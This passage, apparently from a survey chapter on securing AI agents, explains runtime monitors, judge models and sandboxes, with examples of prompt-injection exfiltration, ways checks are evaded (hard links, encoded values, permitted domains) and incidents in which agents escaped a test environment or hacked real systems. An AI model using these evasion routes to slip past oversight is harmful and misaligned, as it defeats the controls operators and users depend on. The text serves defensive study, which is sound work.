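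Neither duty is much use unless the check also has a correct description of each action. *Tether* observes the requests that a command makes to the operating system and translates them into actions such as "copy" and "upload". Its policy proofs cover only what happens after this translation. When Sistla and colleagues set an adversarial agent against an early version, 40% of attacks succeeded, partly because the translation did not account for hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The final test covered only ten tasks, so other gaps may remain, but each repair removes an identifiable cause of failure.

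### When a model gives the verdict

An operator can route every action through one enforcement point, where a judge model allows or refuses it. This provides complete mediation, a single place to change the policy, and a record of every proposed action and verdict. It also ensures that refused actions are blocked, which an instruction in a system prompt cannot do.

For this design, the induction proves the invariant that every message in the log has a recorded approval from the judge, because the enforcement point allows only approved messages. But nothing proves that the judge approves only messages that comply with Alice's rule. If the judge can make even one wrong approval, the decision premise is false for the invariant that every logged message complies with the rule, so the design keeps the judge's error rate.

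The same limit applies when a person decides. *Agenra* verifies that an approval exists and is unused, but it does not check the reviewer's judgement.

Fixed code can be wrong too, as with the blind copies, but a developer can state the test *R* ⊆ *K* precisely and prove that the code carries it out for every input.

Sistla and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision on recorded runs of coding agents, some with a hidden harmful task. The judge was an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. In one configuration it also received the text of *Tether*'s policy.

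| Check | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Judge with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Judge with *Tether*'s policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours *Tether* because it includes only runs whose actions *Tether* could trace and uses a policy refined on benchmark runs. Some of the judge's misses also came from missing information, since its input included the command that started a script but not what the script did. Its errors in applying the policy are better evidence of its limits. It sometimes allowed connections to addresses outside the approved list, although a program can check the list exactly. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

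A model's verdict also takes more computation. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed rules, compared its gate with a language model that read the dialogue before each change. Over 250 simulated conversations, the language model was called 347 times, once per decision, while the gate used no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. The share of tasks completed did not differ significantly between the two.

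The designs can be combined if the model can only add refusals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses this arrangement for agents that revise themselves, so a model's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. Write *D* for the fixed rule and *J* for the judge. If an action needs approval from both *D* and *J*, every allowed action still satisfies *D*, and the induction needs no change. Alice's judge could then stop a rude message to a contact, which the address rule would allow. If either approval were enough, one mistake by the judge could let a message go to the attacker. Requiring both reduces utility whenever the judge refuses a harmless action.

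### What must be trusted before and after

Moving the decision out of the model changes the trusted computing base. For the rule on Alice's messages, the guarantee depends on the following.

| What must work correctly | System prompt only | One check, verdict from a judge model | One check, verdict from a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's model, on every email | Yes | No | No |
| The judge model, on every proposed message | Not present | Yes | Not present |
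| The routing of every message through the check | Not present | Yes | Yes |
| The description of each message that the check receives | Not present | Yes | Yes |
| The rule | As text for the model to interpret | As text for the judge to interpret | As code |
| The contact list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mail tool, operating system and hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fixed rule needs more supporting parts than the system prompt does, but it removes the component whose input the attacker writes and whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. Engineers can inspect and test the parts they add, and can sometimes prove them correct.

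The remaining base can still be large. For *Tether*, it includes the Linux kernel, the software that traces commands, the file-system layer that holds changes until the verdict, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's own compiler and proof checker. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify is realistic for the policy code, but not for the kernel underneath it.

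## Which policies a runtime monitor can enforce

The induction proof works for any rule that a check can test before each action, such as a limit on payments. Some reasonable policies don't take that form. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes one run of a program and can intervene only by stopping the program. A *run* is the possibly endless sequence of actions that the program takes. The monitor's decisions can depend on the actions so far, but not on what the program will do next or what it would have done with other data.

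Such a monitor can enforce a policy only under three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. Later actions must not be able to correct a violation, because the program could end before they happen. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of actions. Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*.

### A payment limit, a promised reply and a secret

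A daily spending limit like the one in Wu and colleagues' example is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a specific payment, which the monitor can block. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar rule, a daily cap for each recipient, which needs one counter per recipient per day. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an attacker who could change it could exceed the cap. Rules that compare several steps can have the same weakness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they may depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to.

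"Alice eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property. The reply may still come however long she has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property, because an hour without a reply is a violation. The monitor still can't enforce the deadline by stopping the assistant, since that would not produce a reply. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account to separate actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

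A runtime monitor cannot enforce the policy "Nothing the assistant sends depends on the account number" for a different reason. Suppose the assistant sends a stranger the word "yes". To determine whether that reveals anything about the number, the monitor would have to know what the assistant would have sent if the number had been different. The policy is a property of a set of runs, so the monitor cannot check it by observing only one.

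Blocking messages can create a leak. Suppose the monitor blocks any message that contains the last four digits of Alice's account number, and an injected instruction makes the assistant send the attacker all 10,000 four-digit numbers, one per message. The attacker receives 9,999 messages and learns the digits from the missing number.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one Alice wants. Schneider's example is a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks any attempt to send. Messages sent before the read cannot depend on the file's contents, and the monitor blocks all later ones. For Alice, the equivalent rule would block Send and Fetch once the assistant had looked up her account number, even for harmless messages.

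Several stop-only monitors on the same run enforce all their policies together. A developer can therefore split a complicated policy into simple rules and give each its own monitor.

### Exact checks on text and on actions

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it also needs a procedure that recognises violations. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a case is forbidden. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses this condition to compare guards that check text with monitors that check actions.

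They call a guard *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They first prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a string *w* is forbidden, we can run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces *w*, which must happen eventually. We then give *w* and that prompt to the guard. Its verdict is correct, so this procedure decides the policy.

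If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could list them in a table and reverse those verdicts, and the corrected guard would decide the policy.

The second theorem replaces strings with sequences of actions. Let Bad be the set of forbidden sequences, where every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor stops the program just before its actions would form a sequence in Bad, and never stops it otherwise. Such a monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable. If Bad is decidable, the monitor can test whether adding the proposed action to the actions so far would form a sequence in Bad. Conversely, an exact monitor can be used to decide Bad by feeding it a sequence one action at a time, because the monitor allows every action exactly when the sequence is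 permitted.

The two theorems have the same form, but the difference between them matters in practice when an agent writes code. Suppose Alice's assistant writes a script, and the policy forbids messages to addresses outside her contact list. The script might run a long calculation and message a stranger only if the calculation finishes. A guard that reads the script would have to predict whether the calculation will finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. A monitor avoids this problem by checking the recipient against the list when the script tries to send a message.

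This is a good reason to check actions instead of the text that requests them, but only if the violation is itself an action that the monitor can observe and stop. If the policy forbids emailing anyone a script that would ever do harm, the monitor has to judge the script before delivery and faces the same problem as the guard. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the harmful action there. Text checks can also be exact when their policy is simple enough, such as blocking a fixed list of phrases.

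Neither theorem gives an average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, Amer and colleagues describe a guard that blocks every forbidden string and has an arbitrarily small probability of blocking a permitted one. It passes the permitted strings in a large enough finite set of likely outputs and blocks everything else. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build such a guard for every finite set, but the example shows that a guard with infinitely many possible errors can still err rarely in ordinary use. However, if an attacker makes a share α of the requests and succeeds in a fraction σ of those, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ, whatever the average error on ordinary outputs.

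Real models also have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. An exact guard for such a model therefore exists in principle, for example as a lookup table too large to build. The first theorem rules out a general method that would work for every policy and every length, but it doesn't prove that any particular product lacks an exact guard.

The paper is a first-version preprint from November 2026. Its proofs are short and follow from classical results, as Amer and colleagues acknowledge, so they are easier to rely on than proofs in a new preprint usually are.

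### Clearing programs in advance

In some systems, a gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run. In another November 2026 preprint, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks whether written rules could make that decision for every program. In his model, a rulebook is a finite set of rules, and each verdict must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

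His main example is a program that tries to solve a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If a sound rulebook could certify every safe program, we could identify every calculation that never finishes by searching for certificates, which Turing's theorem shows is impossible.

If a policy bans an action, anyone can confirm a violation by running the program until it takes that action, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every safe program. If a policy requires a program to eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm compliance for every compliant program. The same is true of a policy that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, because an observer can't distinguish a run that has stopped publishing from one that is slow.

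Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't provide that certificate, because finding it would trigger the violation, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. For four simple certifiers, the program was as long as the certifier's own code plus a wrapper of about 940 characters.

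With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide whether any program breaks the rule within *T* steps by running it for that long. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the verdict arrives before the limit, it is wrong.

The theorem still allows many useful checks. Its examples of programs that a rulebook must miss are contrived, and nobody would want to run most of them. A gatekeeper can also reject any program it can't certify, as the Linux kernel does with small extension programs. This rejects some safe programs too, and how many depends on the checker. In Pérez-Acle's enumeration of very small machines, the crude rule "admit only machines that contain no forbidden action" admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state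 machines.

His simulations suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause the difficulty. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none, regardless of program length. But random programs are a poor model of what an attacker would write, because an attacker can delay the forbidden action for as long as necessary.

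The theorem also doesn't apply to most tool calls. A payment request with a recipient and an amount is a record, not a program, so a monitor can check it without predicting anything. The theorem matters for agents that write and run code, but the operator can run that code behind a monitor instead of certifying it first.

The monitor is itself a program that should have no exploitable flaw. Kang and Kim (2026) conclude in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, as Anderson did about tiger teams, that failed attacks don't prove a system safe. Their example is OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested that environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Better attack-finding models will find more such flaws within a given budget, but Kang and Kim prove that any search with a computable budget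 will still report "no exploit" for infinitely many programs that have one.

Undecidability means that no single procedure works for all programs, but one can still prove that a particular monitor is correct if it is written to be provable. Sistla and colleagues, for example, verified policies written this way in Lean.

### Holding an action back

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action without stopping the run, and insert actions of their own. By suppressing an action and inserting it later, such a monitor can hold the action until it has more information.

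A policy might require the accounts team to eventually confirm every payment. This is not a safety property, because the confirmation could always come later. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must decide when the assistant proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the money will be sent and the confirmation may never come. If it refuses, it may block a payment that the team would have confirmed.

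An *edit automaton* holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both in order. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never happens. Ray uses this example to prove that edit automata enforce strictly more policies than a check that must decide before each irreversible action. This remains true even if the check can substitute a different action.

Holding an action helps only if the agent can continue without its result. The monitor still observes only one run, so it can't determine exactly whether a message depends on a secret.

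### KAIROS

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents that run code. Its monitor can release, refuse or defer an effect. Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a software project, and the agent reads a guide that tells it to install a script that runs every time someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but this one comes from an attacker. KAIROS defers the installation, and the agent continues as if it had succeeded. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the developer's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses that request, and KAIROS then discards the script.

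The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and KAIROS treats its effects in three ways.

- File changes go into a copy that only the agent sees. KAIROS later applies them to the real files or discards them.
- Requests that change something elsewhere, such as posting a message, wait at a network proxy. The agent receives a stand-in response in the meantime.
- Requests that fetch a page cannot wait, because the agent needs the content. KAIROS has to decide on them before sending them.

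The original attack on Alice uses a fetch with her account number in the address, so holding the request would not help her. The monitor still has to decide correctly when the request is made.

For each effect, the policy first applies any explicit prohibition. It then checks whether the values that determine the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to that destination. If both checks pass, KAIROS releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the effect to an *oracle*, which can be a person or, as in the tests, a separate language model that is given the user's task and the record of the run. The oracle can release only deferred effects and can't override a refusal. A group of held effects must get a verdict before any of them takes effect externally, and no later than the end of the task.

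Even if the agent is hostile, KAIROS guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused effect is never visible outside. These guarantees require that the virtual machine has no other route out, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the company serving the agent's model does not cooperate with the attacker.

The monitor can still release the wrong effects. The policy recognises trusted and sensitive data by matching values, so the match fails if an agent encodes the account number before sending it. The oracle reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can make mistakes like any other judge model.

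Hempel and colleagues measured how well the decisions work on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. The table includes Progent and CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and runs it under rules about where data may flow.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
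| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. However, the strict policy in the last row halved the number of completed tasks, which is too large a drop to dismiss. This doesn't show that waiting itself helps, because the strict version removes both the holding and the oracle, and Hempel and colleagues did not test a version that consults the same oracle immediately. They also note that existing benchmarks contain no attacks built from individually legitimate steps, where waiting should matter most.

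On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, KAIROS reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often needed the results of held effects. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Against AutoDojo, an attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds, attack success was 8.8%, compared with 52.4% for the undefended agent. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

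The approach requires the operator to confine the agent to the monitored routes, decrypt its network traffic at the proxy, and supply file storage that can undo changes. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so a second effect that needs holding forces an early decision on the first. KAIROS also can't erase anything from the agent's context. If the oracle refuses a held message, the stand-in response stays there, and KAIROS has to tell the agent that the message was never sent.

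The delay is small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The oracle's calls increased token use by 17.7% without an attack and 33.6% under attack. These overheads and the attack results come from different set-ups. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected KAIROS to them through an adapter that supplied each tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary, the monitor observes only file operations and network requests, and a policy can express fewer rules about them.

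## Where the check sits: tool call, web request, operating system or network

KAIROS's rules are limited outside its benchmarks because of where its check sits. A check's position determines which actions must pass through it and how much information it has about each one.

Christodorescu and colleagues list several places where conventional systems can enforce rules, including the hardware, the operating system kernel, the process and the network, each suited to a different kind of rule. An agent goes straight from a request in ordinary language to a tool call, with no layers in between, and they warn that checking only tool calls can leave gaps. The size of the gaps depends on the tools. Alice's email assistant has a few specific tools, while a coding agent can run almost anything on a developer's computer.

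### Tool calls and shell commands

When Alice's assistant calls Send, the recipient and the text arrive in separate fields, so a check can compare the recipient with her contact list without any other information. Checks on tool calls suit rules about purpose because the tool's name identifies the kind of action.

A coding agent usually has one general tool, which runs any shell command. The command is a line of text, and the same line can have different effects. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a company's server inventory but must not upload it.

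1. The agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as before.

The monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the two tool calls are identical. A check that parsed commands and remembered earlier ones could track this simple copy. It would have much more trouble with a Python script, because the command contains only the script's name. Refusing all scripts would avoid this problem, but it would make a coding agent much less useful because the agent couldn't run code.

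### Clicks and the semantic gap

Browser agents have the opposite problem, because each tool call does too little to show what action the agent is taking. Suppose Alice's assistant has no Send tool and works through her webmail page by clicking and typing. A click at (246, 1023) might open a message or delete it, depending on the page and the screen resolution, so a rule that allows that click has no stable meaning. The policy concerns deleting mail or spending money, but the check receives only coordinates and keystrokes. Security researchers call this mismatch the *semantic gap*.

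Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that rules on individual browser actions are also easy to get around. They started from a real attack, in which text in a GitHub issue directed OpenAI's Operator agent to copy the user's private email address from the site Hacker News. When they forbade another browser agent to navigate to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Nobody can list every sequence of clicks that leads to a page.

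Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request pages from a website or submit changes. Adding a login key to an account on GitLab, another project-hosting site, sends a POST request to one particular address no matter how the agent reaches the button, so a rule can be written for that request.

### How ceLLMate decides

The check still requires a way to interpret each request. Meng and colleagues propose that a site's developers publish an *agent sitemap*, which maps requests to named actions. In their Amazon example, a request for the cart page is "ViewCart", and a POST to the ordering address is "PlaceOrder". Policies use these names to allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition.

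Suppose the user limits orders to $50. The total appears only on the checkout page, not in the order request, and the page is gone by the time the browser sends that request. ceLLMate reads the total while the page is open and stores it. When the agent places the order, ceLLMate recognises the request, compares the stored total with the limit, and allows or blocks the request. It blocks requests to unrelated sites by default.

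An agent could keep each order under the limit and still check out two carts at $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count orders. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out before the page updates, the stored total is out of date. The prototype slows the agent down to avoid this, but a full solution needs the site to help, for instance by disabling the checkout button until the new total appears. The rule also relies on the page displaying the right total, which is a weaker basis than a value in the request itself.

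Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's security on two GitLab tasks from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents. WASP's own injections succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model they tried, so they replaced the agent with 12 scripts that directly carried out the attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts.

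Every script needed an action that the policy excluded, so the test confirms that the enforcement works but doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions. ceLLMate doesn't examine the text of a permitted comment or track where it came from. An injected instruction could still make the agent copy a confidential issue into a public comment.

ceLLMate also depends on the sitemap, which Meng and colleagues say must include every security-relevant action on the site. Where it is incomplete, they say, only the protections that existed before apply. They wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 GitLab functions. ceLLMate also doesn't interpret WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates, because each site has its own message format.

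Web requests can be intercepted by a browser extension, by the browser itself, or outside the browser. ceLLMate is a Chrome extension, which is easy to install but relies on no other extension interfering with the requests. Building the check into the browser would give the strongest mediation, but the browser's maker would have to add it, or someone would have to maintain a modified version. A check outside the browser can block traffic reliably, but tends to be coarse and may affect other programs. ceLLMate increased page-loading time by 7% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap, but this delay is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

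### Files, processes and system calls

To open a file or a network connection, a program normally has to send the operating system's kernel a request, called a *system call*. A check on system calls therefore covers scripts and any programs they start, without analyzing their code. *Tether* works at this level. In the inventory example, it detects from the copy command's system calls that the command read the inventory and then wrote to the report. *Tether* then marks the report as sensitive and refuses the next upload.

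The calls don't show whether the data written depended on the data read. *Tether* assumes that it did, which catches more leaks but causes false alarms. When an agent searches a whole directory with grep, for example, grep opens every file, including secret ones, and *Tether* treats the agent as having read the secrets. This accounts for 17 of the 74 harmless runs it blocked in Sistla and colleagues' tests. Another 50 of the blocked runs involved edits to protected files, such as the system's list of user accounts, that were not part of the requested task. Sistla and colleagues consider those refusals correct, and an operator might agree.

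System calls reveal too little about some activity. A database query travels over an ordinary connection, so the system calls don't identify the records involved. Detailed tracing also stops when the main command exits, so a background process could act unobserved afterwards. *Tether* can refuse database connections and background processes, but this reduces utility. If an agent inserts harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit, the system calls look the same as for a helpful edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another can be judged only by examining content.

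A check in the operating system helps Alice's assistant less. If the assistant's mail tool runs on the provider's servers, her operating system handles an encrypted connection to the provider and can't read the recipient's address from it.

### Destinations on the network

A firewall or proxy with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, covers every program on the machine behind it. It can stop a coding agent's script from contacting a server that isn't on the list, whatever language the script uses. But most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can detect the destination and the amount of data, not the page requested or the contents. *Tether*'s prototype decrypts traffic only for the simulated services in its tests.

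For Alice, an allowlist would block Fetch from contacting the attacker's server. It wouldn't protect her from Send, because reading her mail and writing to a stranger both require connecting to the same provider. If the check covered only the assistant's requests, it would also miss the attack on Copilot described earlier, because that request came from the user's browser after a click.

| Place of the check | Alice's assistant emails a stranger | A coding agent's script uploads a secret file | What can avoid the check |
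|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Recipient and text | The command that starts the script | Effects inside scripts and tools |
| Web request in the browser | The site's "send" request, if the assistant uses webmail | Nothing, if the script runs outside the browser | Other programs, WebSockets, actions missing from the sitemap |
| Operating system | A connection to the mail provider | The file read and the connection opened | Effects on remote servers, database contents |
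| Network | A connection to the mail provider | The destination, and the contents only after decryption | Local damage, misuse of a permitted destination |

An operator can use one layer to stop requests from bypassing a check at another. Suppose the network allows Alice's assistant to contact only a mail gateway, which applies the contact-list rule to each message. The network rule supports the routes premise of the earlier proof, and the gateway supports the decision premise. Both are needed, because the network can't identify recipients and the gateway can't stop a connection that goes around it. The isolated tool network in *Stop Means Stop* works the same way.

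### Anthropic's three designs

Products differ in how much of the user's computer the agent needs to access, which affects where the boundary can go. Anthropic described three arrangements in May 2026.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that handles a program's system calls so that most of them never reach the host's kernel. The container's files disappear when the session ends, and it has no access to the user's computer. The agent can therefore do little damage, but it also can't work on a user's local project. Anthropic's main concern in this design is protecting its servers and keeping customers separate.

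Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The agent can read files and can write within the project's folder, and the sandbox denies network access by default. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it. A persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

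Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and file system. The machine can access the folder the user selects and a settings folder, while the user's stored credentials stay outside it. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, and no component could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop out and left code execution inside.

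Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to interact with other programs on the computer. It treats them like any other software a user installs. The virtual machine no longer confines these tools, so an administrator has to consider each one separately.

Strong isolation can also interfere with other security tools. Companies use endpoint monitoring software to look for suspicious behaviour on employees' computers, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

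### Project settings that ran before the trust prompt

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project's files take effect before that question. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings file defined a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file at start-up, so the attacker's command could run before the developer answered.

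The trust prompt was a check, but it came too late to block this action. A monitor on the model's tool calls wouldn't have helped either, because the program ran the command without the model proposing it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. It advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

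### An approved domain and someone else's account

In the Cowork flaw described earlier, an injected instruction uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account even though the request went through the network proxy. The proxy checked the destination against its allowlist, which included Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. Stopping the upload would have required checking which account the request used, and nothing did that.

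Cowork needs Anthropic's own service, so that domain had to stay on the list of allowed domains. The new proxy requires the session's own token, so the decision now depends on the contents of the request rather than its destination. The proxy also closes a less obvious route by blocking request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant". An attacker who controls the agent can use every function reachable through an allowed domain. For example, an operator might allow a code-hosting site to let a coding agent download libraries, but the same site may accept uploads to anyone's account. The same concern applies to ceLLMate, whose sample Amazon policy also permits requests to a few supporting domains, including Amazon's advertising system. The operator would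 have to consider what an attacker could do through each of them. Where possible, a rule should specify the operation and the account as well as the domain.

Anthropic also observes that the established components, including gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is some evidence for using well-tested isolation software, though the proxy also had the harder task of deciding which traffic to permit.

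### Isolation that nobody had tested

Operators can also be wrong about whether a boundary exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment, had noticed the error. The false statement in the prompt also led the models to mistake the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

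Anthropic found these incidents only by reviewing about 141,000 past test runs. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, with the same cause. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during another test that Irregular ran. Irregular said that Gemini wasn't supposed to have internet access either.

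The parties seem to have understood the set-up differently. Freestone (2026), in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, summarises an account by Irregular in which the models had "permitted internet access", although Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had none. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

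Anthropic concludes that checking every internet path before the runs and monitoring them live would have exposed the problem sooner. The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from each machine and confirm that the attempt fails. This check detects a connection left open by mistake, but not an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used to break out of their test environment in July.

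## Rule engines that decide on each tool call

An operator who requires every tool call to pass a check also needs rules for that check to apply. A *rule engine* compares each proposed call with written rules and returns a verdict.

1. The runtime intercepts the call before the tool runs and gives the engine the tool's name and arguments.
2. The engine selects the rules for that tool and looks up any records they depend on, such as the number of messages already sent.
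3. The engine returns "allow" or "refuse".
4. The runtime runs an allowed call. If the engine refuses, the runtime gives the model an error message in place of the tool's result, and the agent continues.

### A policy for one request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an engine of this kind. Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read an email from her accountant, Ben, and reply to it. Her account number has eight digits. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, a policy for this request could be:

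```
allow  read_emails  when sender == "ben@example.com"
allow  send_email   when to == "ben@example.com" and cc == "" and bcc == ""
forbid send_email   when body matches "[0-9]{8}"
```

The condition in the last rule is true when the message contains eight digits in a row.

The assistant proposes a message to Ben that reads "Thanks, I'll pay on Friday." Progent collects both rules for `send_email` and checks the forbid rule first. The message has no run of eight digits, so that rule doesn't apply. All the conditions of the allow rule hold, so the call goes ahead unchanged.

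Suppose Ben's email contains text from an attacker, and the model tries to send "Account 1234 5678" to an outside address. The forbid rule doesn't apply, because the space in the number keeps it from matching the pattern. The allow rule doesn't apply either, because the address doesn't match. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, so it blocks the message. It would also refuse a call to Fetch, because the policy doesn't mention that tool.

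By default, Progent's error message gives the reason for the refusal, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's request. This gives the agent a chance to drop the attacker's goal and finish the reply to Ben. A developer can also set a rule to stop the agent or ask the user.

The address rule is exact, but the digit pattern can miss account numbers in the text. For example, the assistant could still send Ben the message "Account 1234 5678", so this policy keeps the number from strangers but not from him.

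### How the policy follows the task

The example policy applies least privilege to a single request. Few people would write a new policy for each request, so Progent uses a language model to write it from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers more information. Progent then decides whether to allow each call without using the model.

Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. It adopts the new policy automatically if it allows only calls that the current policy already allows. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict Slack messages to that name. A policy that would allow any additional call needs approval, which can come from a person or a standing setting.

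This guarantee doesn't establish that the initial policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent and adds that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the approver rejects the change.

### Progent on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the figures in this field, simulates four settings: banking, workplace chat in Slack, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instructions appear in the results that the agent's tools return. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

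Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. They also added a fixed policy that always allowed harmless read-only tools.

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent's headline result, a fall from 39.9% to 1.0%, comes from the configuration with automatic approval, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. They report that Progent maintained utility. An earlier account of Progent gives the figures as 41% and 2%, probably from a previous version of the paper.

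Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it reads any untrusted text. Only 6% of the later updates would have allowed additional calls.

Progent applies its rules exactly, so unless the software has a fault, each attack that still succeeded used a call that the policy allowed. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well the policies fitted the tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped those too.

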